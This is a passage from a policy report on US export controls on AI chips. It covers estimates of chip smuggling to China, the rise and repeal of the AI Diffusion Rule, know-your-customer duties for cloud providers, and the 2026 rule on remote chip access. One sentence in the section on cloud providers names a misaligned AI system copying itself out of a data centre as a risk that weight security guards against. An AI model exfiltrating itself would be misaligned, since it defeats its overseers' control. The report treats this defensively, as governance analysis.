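| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch used part of the CNAS method.

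Epoch estimated in two ways how many chips had been smuggled into China. It first added up alleged cases of diversion from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method estimated the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year, which Epoch put at anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. The first method gave a middle estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. A weighted blend of the two gave about 660,000.

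Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch put between 10% and 80%. If 200,000 H100-equivalents of the known cases are real, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

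Two unproven cases make up almost 90% of the diverted computing power that Epoch counted. In the larger one, US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. Prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million of servers reached China, though other passages in the indictment suggest they believe at least half of the total did.

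The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US authorities have investigated it for suspected smuggling since 2024, and it denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch treated the difference of 50,000 as possible smuggling but said the real number could be zero. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal has since alleged a far larger flow of chips, worth about $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed reportedly imported from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade. Smuggled chips can sell for up to twice the maker's price, but even twice $4.6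 billion is less than $12 billion.

Epoch's numbers also imply that China had roughly 8% or 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and smuggling brought its total to nearly 1.9 million. Epoch put the smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's stock, which makes that stock about 22 million. Without smuggling, China's share would have been between 5% and 6%. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and nobody can observe how many chips China would have had without the controls.

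Chinese developers have complained of a chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Developers have some incentive to claim a shortage, since it excuses setbacks and makes successes more impressive. The licence applications are better evidence because they came from companies prepared to pay for the chips. If most of the 3.4 million chips they requested were H200s, these companies wanted to buy more computing power in six months than Epoch thought the whole country had. However, buyers who expect to receive only part of an order may ask for more than they need.

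On this evidence, the controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but determined buyers can still get chips. The controls therefore do more to support an American lead than to prevent state misuse, because a lead depends on the total amount of compute, while an army may need only a few thousand chips.

### Would the leader spend its lead on caution?

One argument for export controls is that they reduce the risk of accidents by widening American developers' lead over China, which gives them more time for safety work. A developer with a large lead can delay a model to test it or fix a fault without being overtaken, whereas one with a small lead would see every month of testing as helping its Chinese competitors.

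Robert Work's remark about autonomous weapons gives this some support, since it implies that a country with no close rival would be more careful. But Work was describing a military, which has one chain of command. Several companies develop frontier AI in the United States, and they also compete with one another.

A longer lead over China would not ease the competition between American developers. In an invented example, the leading American developer is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one and two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it spends six months on extra safety work, it is still three months ahead of China but four months behind the competitor, which has taken its customers and perhaps its investors. It would face the same loss at home if the controls had stretched the lead over China to two years. The pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw at Uber likewise came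 from other companies' test cars, with no foreign power involved.

The argument works better if the US government requires every American developer to do the six months of safety work, so that none falls behind the others by doing it. The lead over China then removes a common objection to the requirement. Export controls might therefore make domestic regulation easier to pass, but the government would still have to pass it. The conditions on H200 sales, for example, covered supply, buyers, chip testing and tariffs, but not how American companies train their own models.

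A safety delay would also conflict with Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead, because it would use up some of that lead. Officials could resolve the conflict by saying how large a lead is enough, but Sullivan held that the earlier practice of setting a sufficient margin no longer suited the times.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. Chips are one input, and a country with far fewer of them can still produce competitive models. AFP's report in The Standard noted that recent models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had increased the pressure on American developers. Lian Jye Su, an industry analyst, told AFP that Chinese developers were still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips for training. A developer that fears smuggled chips or an efficient competitor may behave as if it had no lead, even if its lead is in fact large.

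Fewer chips in China should mean fewer large training runs there that could go wrong, however cautious American developers are. This part of the argument about accidents assumes that a Chinese developer short of compute would cut back on training rather than testing.

### Fewer competitors or a harder race?

Export controls could lower structural risk by leaving so few developers with enough compute for frontier models that an agreement among them would be easier to negotiate and check. They could also raise it by convincing China that it is in a contest it must not lose.

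The argument that the controls limit the number of competitors depends on China being unable to replace the chips it cannot buy. McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, limits on chipmaking equipment make it costlier for China to produce chips in very large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they could use Chinese ones at a higher cost.

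Huawei's chip output has depended partly on foreign factories. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that Huawei relied on stockpiled chips of this kind through 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis expected that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon have enough capacity to take over. Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's advanced production under a conservative forecast. In September 2026, Huawei said that its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule.

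Huang long argued that the restrictions were driving China's progress in chipmaking. The December 2024 rule partly supports him, since BIS described how China had responded to the equipment controls by funding research, new factories and domestic toolmakers. But BIS also wrote that Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry for decades, so the controls cannot have created that ambition. When the United States relaxed the controls, China was offered hundreds of thousands of H200s, but its government held most of them at the border. This is the clearest test of Huang's argument, because the offer should have weakened China's drive for self-reliance if that drive were mainly a reaction to American restrictions. Perhaps four years of controls had already persuaded the Chinese government that American supply was unreliable, in which case the early restrictions did lasting damage that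 later sales could not undo. The evidence fits that explanation about as well as it fits a fixed policy of self-reliance.

Chinese self-reliance in chips would make any later joint limit harder to operate, because an agreement would also have to monitor a second supply chain outside the reach of US law. The controls may therefore slow China now but reduce the leverage that a shared slowdown would need.

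The controls have had a mixed effect on relations between the two governments. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An obvious one was to resume China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since its suspension of that ban was about to expire. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needed to stop a "spiral" of export controls.

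Yet the two governments kept talking about AI despite the dispute. Earlier in the year they had agreed to improve communication about its risks and to extend a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI. Sullivan thinks that disputes and talks can continue side by side. In a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition", and that this took deep and constant diplomacy. This implies that the calming influence comes from diplomacy rather than from the controls. The approach also leaves out the firmer bargain that the structural argument calls for, in which the United States would accept limits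 on its own developers in return for limits on China's.

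## What was the AI Diffusion Rule for, and why was it withdrawn?

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS extended its licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also created an export control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. The withdrawal is still informative because the rule combined several controls with different purposes, and new officials had to decide which to keep.

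### How the rule worked

The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, formed the most favoured group. Their companies could buy advanced chips for use inside the group without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders. The least favoured group was China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, for which BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence. Most countries were in a middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) put their number at about 120.

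Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve sales until the chips it had licensed reached the cap, and refuse them afterwards. A country could have its cap raised by up to 100% if its government gave assurances to the United States.

Small orders needed no licence. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which the White House described as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs", according to National Law Review (2026). These chips did not count toward the national cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. If 1,700 H100s did useful work 40% of the time, they would need nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations. The exception was therefore ample for universities and ordinary companies but of little use for training a frontier model.

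Operators of large data centres could apply to become "validated end users", which let them import chips without a licence for each shipment and outside the national caps. A company from the United States or an allied country could obtain a single approval for data centres almost anywhere. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power inside the favoured group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 250,000 of them outside the favoured group, but no more than 70,000 in India. To expand further in India, it would first have to expand elsewhere. Other companies could seek approval for one country at a time, with an allowance that grew from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.

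Approved operators had to meet the security standards that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. They had to vet everyone with unescorted access to the data centre, and either keep guards on patrol around the clock or install an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. They had to report the number and location of their chips twice a year. They also had to have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and make sure nobody used the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

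The control on weights applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Exporting the weights to any country would require a licence, although companies from the favoured group had broad exemptions. BIS would by default refuse applications for recipients based outside that group. It also claimed authority over any such model trained abroad on chips covered by US export law. Approved operators would have to store the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave those devices. If a connection was fast enough to transfer the weights out within six months, the operator would have to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined interface.

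The 10^26 threshold could rise without a new rule. BIS exempted any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model. As published models improved, the control would apply only to larger and larger training runs.

### What BIS and the White House wanted from it

The risks that BIS listed in the preamble were all forms of misuse. Citing US intelligence agencies, it named much the same dangers as in its controls on China. These included military uses, mass surveillance, cyberattacks, and weapons of mass destruction made by non-experts. Its main example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives a novice protocols and troubleshooting help.

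The White House put more weight on America's position. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it wrote that the country must not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". It also promised to stop chip smuggling and close loopholes in the earlier controls.

The control on model weights addressed misuse most directly. Chip restrictions alone are easy to get around if finished models can be stolen. But the control exempted published models, so it protected only the advantage that the best closed models had over the best published ones. A foreign intelligence service might steal a closed model to get that advantage, but a novice who wanted help with a weapon could download a published one.

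BIS also wanted frontier training to stay in places it trusted, and the caps alone would not have achieved this. A middle-group country that pooled its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s in one cluster could have performed 10^26 operations in about two months. The rule also barred approved operators, unless they had permission from BIS, from training a model above that threshold outside the favoured group, or renting out chips for such training to a company based outside it. They could still rent out chips for running models. BIS wrote that it would forbid this only if the United States placed equivalent restrictions on domestic data centres.

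Keeping the largest training runs in allied countries makes theft harder and lets a friendly government inspect them for accident risks. The rule did not provide for such inspections. Its 19 paragraphs of conditions for approved operators covered matters such as ownership, guards, shipping and staff, but none required anyone to test a model for dangerous behaviour, so an American company could meet them all and still train a system it could not control.

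The country groups and caps also influenced which countries would depend on the United States for computing power. A government that wanted more chips had to negotiate with Washington, and an approved operator had to show that it no longer relied on advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. Like the controls on China, these requirements served the American position more than they reduced any of the three kinds of risk. The rule might have eased structural risk by keeping the number of frontier developers small, but BIS set no limit on how much computing power American developers could use at home, so they would still have raced one another.

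### Objections and replies

Nvidia opposed the rule, which would have limited its sales in most of the world. US allies and American AI companies also pushed back, arguing that it could weaken competitiveness and undermine innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. The European Commission objected that the rule restricted some EU members, and said that chip sales to the EU were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS had placed ten of the EU's 27 members in the favoured group and capped chip exports to the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria. A company could therefore face different limits in different countries within the EU's single market.

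Some of the replies came from ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a discussion of the new rule. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND and one of the main advocates of compute governance, argued that the rule might reduce paperwork. Microsoft, for example, had needed a licence for every shipment of chips to the United Arab Emirates, and a single approval could now cover its data centres around the world. Heim also questioned how many chips the middle-group countries were buying for themselves. If American cloud companies owned most of the data centres there, the caps would matter less than they seemed to, because an approved company's chips did not count towards them. He said settling this would take better data on where chips were going.

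Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, defended the rule as a way to find out where AI chips went. BIS had few staff to inspect foreign data centres and no baseline record of where those centres were. Goodrich thought that only a worldwide scheme could reveal where chips went, unless the government put tracking mechanisms on them. He was less sure that the Commerce Department could run such a scheme.

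None of this addressed the diplomatic complaint. Heim himself also said that the rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres. The rule restricted rentals for training the very largest models but left most other rentals alone, even though BIS had justified it partly as a way to stop China getting around the earlier controls. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, told ChinaTalk that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

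### A repeal in stages

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported two further reasons, the regulatory burden on companies and the damage to diplomatic relations. BIS complained in particular that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries "to second-tier status". BIS also promised a simpler replacement that would support American dominance in AI.

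These objections concerned the rule's drawbacks, not whether someone might steal a model's weights or smuggle chips to China. On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents that, according to Kharon, showed the administration was concentrating on China's access to advanced chips.

The announcement did not repeal the rule. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the GAO's decision, also held that the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted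 to Congress.

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China to a different part of the regulations, so the delay led exporters to ask whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it remained in force wherever such companies operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

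BIS finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to advanced chips. The table draws on National Law Review and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but the purpose it gives for each part of the Diffusion Rule is this report's own view.

| Part of the export rules in 2025 | Main purpose | After November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Country groups and national caps | Prevent state misuse and strengthen the US position | Removed |
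| Licence exceptions for allied companies and small orders | Spare low-risk buyers | Removed, along with the worldwide licence requirement |
| Programme for approved data-centre operators | Prevent theft and diversion, and keep frontier training in trusted places | Removed |
| Control on closed weights, including those of models trained abroad on US-controlled chips | Prevent misuse | Removed |
| Licence exception for making and storing chips | Keep the supply chain working | Kept |
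| US authority over foreign-made chips | Enforce the other controls | Kept |
| Licence requirement for companies with headquarters in China (from 2023) | Prevent state misuse and preserve the US lead | Kept |

### Which purposes survived

The aim of keeping advanced computing power from China survived best. BIS replaced the caps on about 120 countries with licence requirements for a few countries where it saw a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's account also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. BIS also restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This restriction addresses the gap that Heim described and makes the new rule stricter than the old one on this point.

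As with the earlier controls on China, officials could have written much the same rule whether they cared only about preventing state misuse or only about preserving the American lead. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (January 2025) predicted that the concerns behind the AI Diffusion Rule would continue to motivate Trump officials. This was right about China, but much less so about the theft of weights or the location of frontier training. An American company can now run a large data centre in Malaysia without a licence for its chips, as long as someone files the required monthly reports. No export control on weights stops it from training its largest model there.

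The repeal doesn't show how the new officials viewed AI accidents, because the 2025 rule contained nothing specific to accidents that they could have kept or removed. They dropped the caps but kept the aim the caps were meant to serve, which was to make other countries depend on American technology. Biden's officials had rationed chips and attached conditions to them, while Trump's officials expected to spread American technology by selling more. The two administrations disagreed about trade policy and how to treat allies, and the repeal of the caps is little evidence of how dangerous either thought AI was.

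Diplomacy does not fully explain the withdrawal. The administration was willing to burden Singapore and Brazil when it saw a risk of diversion, so good relations with middle-group countries were not its overriding concern. Diplomacy also does not easily explain why it dropped the control on model weights, which applied to a handful of developers and exempted every published model. BIS could have kept a version of that control without ranking countries or limiting anyone's chip purchases. Officials may have thought that developers already had enough reason to guard their models, or that the control would slow American companies abroad, but dropping it left a gap that chip controls cannot fill.

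## Do know-your-customer duties for cloud providers deter misuse or reveal frontier training?

The rule that replaced the caps in November 2026 regulates chip rental and requires chip sellers and data centres to find out who their customers are. Such know-your-customer (KYC) duties come from two earlier lines of work. US officials targeted foreign hackers who rent ordinary servers under false names, while researchers on compute governance targeted developers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. A provider has to examine a huge number of small accounts to find hackers, but can ignore almost all of them when looking for frontier training.

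### From hackers' servers to large training runs

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. A hacker abroad can rent a server in the United States for a few dollars, attack from it and abandon it before investigators obtain the records. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The rules would also let the department restrict accounts from places or people linked to repeated attacks.

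President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended this plan to large training runs. Providers would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered models that met the order's thresholds of 10^26 operations and 10^20 operations per second.

In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that combined both duties. It would have required American providers and foreign resellers of their services to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and to identify the people who owned or controlled a corporate customer. In practice a provider would have had to question every customer to find out which ones were foreign. If a foreign customer began a covered training run, the provider would have had 15 days to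 report it, with an estimate of the computing operations involved and the expected dates.

The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, removing the instruction to report training runs. His own 2021 order stayed in force, but it only instructs the department to write a rule. The department appears never to have completed one, so the order by itself does not require any provider to check its customers.

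Identity checks would probably have helped investigators more than they would have hindered hackers. A skilled hacker can present a stolen identity, take over someone else's account or rent a server in another country. But the records from those checks would still have let investigators connect two attacks paid for with the same card.

The duty to report training runs would have worked differently. At the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues used, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $390 million, too much to charge to a stolen credit card. The customer would be a large company or a government, and the provider would already know a good deal about it. Biden's order cited the danger of hacking to justify the duty, but the duty's main effect would have been to show the US government which foreign customers were training frontier models on American clouds.

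### A scheme for watching the frontier

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed customer checks mainly to inform the US government about frontier AI development. They wanted the government to get early warning of sudden or worrying advances, build its ability to regulate, and close loopholes in the chip export controls. Checks would apply only above a compute threshold, which officials would adjust with industry's help to cover only high-risk frontier development. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

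Egan and Heim also thought rented compute was easier to control than exported chips. A provider can limit how much a customer gets and can suspend the service at any time, whereas a government has little control over a chip once it has left the country.

The table compares the information in the two designs. The last column is this report's own judgement.

| Information | January 2024 proposal | Egan and Heim | Framing that needs it most |
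|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | All foreign customers | Customers above a compute threshold | Misuse |
| Ownership | People who own or control a corporate customer | Whoever is behind a large customer | Misuse, especially by states using front companies |
| Amount of compute | An estimate for each reported training run | Decides which customers the checks cover | Accident, and structural risk if someone adds up the totals |
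| Kind of workload | Whether the customer is training a large model that could help hackers | Whether the customer is developing a frontier model | Accident |

As in the earlier example of the two rentals, a small customer's identity and ownership matter only when the goal is to prevent misuse. Preventing accidents depends more on advance notice of very large training runs. Enforcing an industry-wide limit requires reliable totals of compute use, but customers' names would be almost unnecessary.

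Know-your-customer duties also miss developers that train models in their own data centres, as Google does. A government that wants to know about those runs has to place duties on the developer. A customer could also divide its work among several clouds and stay below the threshold at each. No single provider would notice, and an authority could detect the split only if it received records from all of them and could recognise the same customer under different names.

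### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond identity checks and gives compute providers four roles in regulation: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. The earlier example of a customer who rented 20,000 H100s for 90 days shows how these roles differ.

As a securer, the provider protects the data centre and the models inside it, so that a thief cannot copy the weights. As a record keeper, it stores the customer's details and the number of chips rented, and passes them to the government when the law requires. As a verifier, it checks the customer's claims. If the customer had declared a run of 10^25 operations, the provider could see that the customer was paying for up to 15 times that much computing. As an enforcer, the provider refuses or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules.

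*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers already have most of the information needed to estimate how much compute a job has used and to tell training from inference. A determined customer might disguise a training run, for instance by generating false internet traffic, but would still have to pay for the chips.

A model's purpose is much harder to establish than the scale of its training. Power use and network traffic do not show whether a customer is training a biology model to design vaccines or pathogens, so the cloud provider has to rely on what the customer says. The provider is therefore better placed to verify the size and type of a run, which matter to someone worried about accidents, than the purpose, which matters to someone worried about misuse. It can help with both concerns by protecting the model's weights, which hinders thieves and also a misaligned system trying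 to copy itself elsewhere.

A cloud provider that reports or refuses a large customer loses that customer's revenue. Some of the biggest providers have also invested in the developers they host, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. A government therefore could not safely rely on the provider alone to decide whether to pause such a customer's training run.

### What the experience of banks suggests

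Egan and Heim borrowed the idea of KYC from banking. A bank has to verify a customer's identity, find out who owns a corporate customer, watch for unusual transactions, and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

These rules have a poor record against people determined to evade them. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards require these firms to identify a company's real owner. But in 48% of replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Reminding the firms of the rules made no difference, and offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less likely to ask for certified documents. A disguised customer could use a company set up this way to open an account with a bank or cloud provider.

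Banks have failed in similar ways. TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in the United States in 2024. Prosecutors said one network had moved more than $470 million through the bank and had given employees gift cards to keep the transactions going. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That estimate leaves little doubt that many criminals get past the checks, though it does not measure deterrence, since nobody knows how many others the checks put off.

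Frontier training should be easier to detect than money laundering. A launderer can split a sum into small payments, send them through many banks and finish within days. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks or months, and few companies can supply them. A provider that discovers the training halfway through can still stop it.

Small-scale misuse has none of these features. A hacker's server looks like any other cheap account, so the banks' record suggests that KYC may work poorly for the purpose the US government first wanted it to serve in the cloud. Foreign states fall in between. They may need many chips, which makes the rental conspicuous, but they can afford a front company with real offices and lawyers. The provider may then have accurate records about a customer that is renting for someone else.

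### How the November 2026 rule works

US export law already contained some narrower duties on rented chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that supplying a cloud provider with chips to train models for companies headquartered in China was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Federal Register terms for H200 sales to China require the recipient to run KYC checks to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

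The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a general rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a presidential order now requires. The rule is interim, and BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

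A server maker that wants to ship AI chips to a data centre in Japan with Chinese customers may need a licence, depending first on where those customers or their ultimate parents have their headquarters. The rule uses the same test as the 2023 controls, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they rent. It applies to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, of which National Law Review counts 22, including China, Russia and Iran.

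The server maker needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit, or 334 of the newer B200s. BIS adds up the compute of data centres that pool their resources over a network, so the Japanese company could not avoid the rule by serving the same customer from two linked sites. BIS decides on licences case by case.

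Holland & Knight notes that the rule also covers indirect access, where a customer from another country uses the chips to train models for a covered company, helps it train models, or supplies it with models. The data centre may therefore need to know something about its customers' customers.

The data centre has to check its customers, and the server maker has to obtain enough information about those checks to show BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in an embargoed country, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the seller has to keep records of the checks and warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need permission.

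If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes the seller knows the sale is prohibited, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This addresses a weakness that Findley, Nielson and Sharman found among sellers of shell companies, many of whom asked no questions. Under this rule, a chip seller gains nothing by staying ignorant, but a data centre can still give convincing false answers.

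The obligations continue after delivery. If the Japanese data centre has no covered customers when the chips arrive but later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" that requires a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in importing them, and that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

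BIS exempted one kind of workload, commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products or content. A data centre needs no licence for compute that a covered company uses only for such a system, as long as the arrangement is reported to BIS. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a system loses the exemption if it also generates text, images or other new content. The owner of a video app could rent 5,000 H100s to choose which clips people see, but the data centre would need a licence if the owner used some of them to write captions. The data centre may find it hard to detect the difference.

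### Does BIS have the authority?

For years BIS told companies that cloud computing was outside its export rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a customer who uses a computer remotely receives no goods, software or technology, so no export takes place.

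BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through the cloud, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale takes BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed new powers, and finds it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

The rule seems easier to defend legally when someone ships a chip, because export law already lets BIS require a licence for goods that the exporter knows are going to a forbidden use. It is harder to defend when the chips stay in the same building under the same owner and only the customer changes. BIS then has to call a new rental contract a transfer of the chips, which comes close to regulating the service itself. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing rentals would lift.

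BIS also said that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023. The rule it issued that October required a licence for chips destined "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this requirement always covered chips for any data centre where such a company used more than half of the computing power, and it advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the claims about past deployments "contestable", and data centres that followed the earlier advice have reason to dispute them.

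The older and newer requirements each catch some rentals that the other misses. If a data centre has 600 H100s and rents 400 to a Chinese company, the rental is below the new limit of 12 million TPP but above the older threshold of half the data centre's capacity. If it has 10,000 and rents 800 to the same company, the rental is over the new limit but is only 8% of capacity.

### How much computing power does China rent?

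Renting has become an important source of compute for Chinese companies. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A quarter would mean one rented chip for every three in China, so Epoch's estimate of nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 would imply more than 600,000 rented abroad. This figure is rough because it combines two groups' estimates for different dates.

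Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips after export controls on China tightened, according to National Law Review. This is consistent with Chinese companies renting chips in those countries, but import figures cannot show how many they rented, because some of the chips may have gone on to China and others serve local customers.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad, perhaps believing this was legal, or used smuggled ones. Know-your-customer checks at data centres would affect only the rentals.

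The estimates show how much compute the new rule could affect, but Chinese companies may lose far less. BIS could approve many of the licences, and companies could rent from several unconnected data centres that are each below the limit. Renting this way would suit a company running finished models better than one training a large model, because training works best on chips with fast connections between them.

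### Far below the frontier

The size of the trigger says a good deal about the rule's purpose. If a customer gets useful work from 758 H100s 40% of the time, then in a year of 31,536,000 seconds they perform:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the 10^26 operations in the 2023 order, so the same chips would need more than ten years to reach it. Training on 8-bit numbers could double the yearly figure, but it would still be below a fifth of 10^26. A developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the trigger, to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Newer chips make little difference to this comparison because the trigger is measured in processing performance, so fewer of them are needed to reach it.

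The trigger is also low by BIS's earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import more than twice as much each year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS drew exporters' attention to data centres of more than 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s draw only about half a megawatt, excluding the rest of the servers and the cooling. Satellites could not detect a rental of that size, so the data centre's own records are the main evidence.

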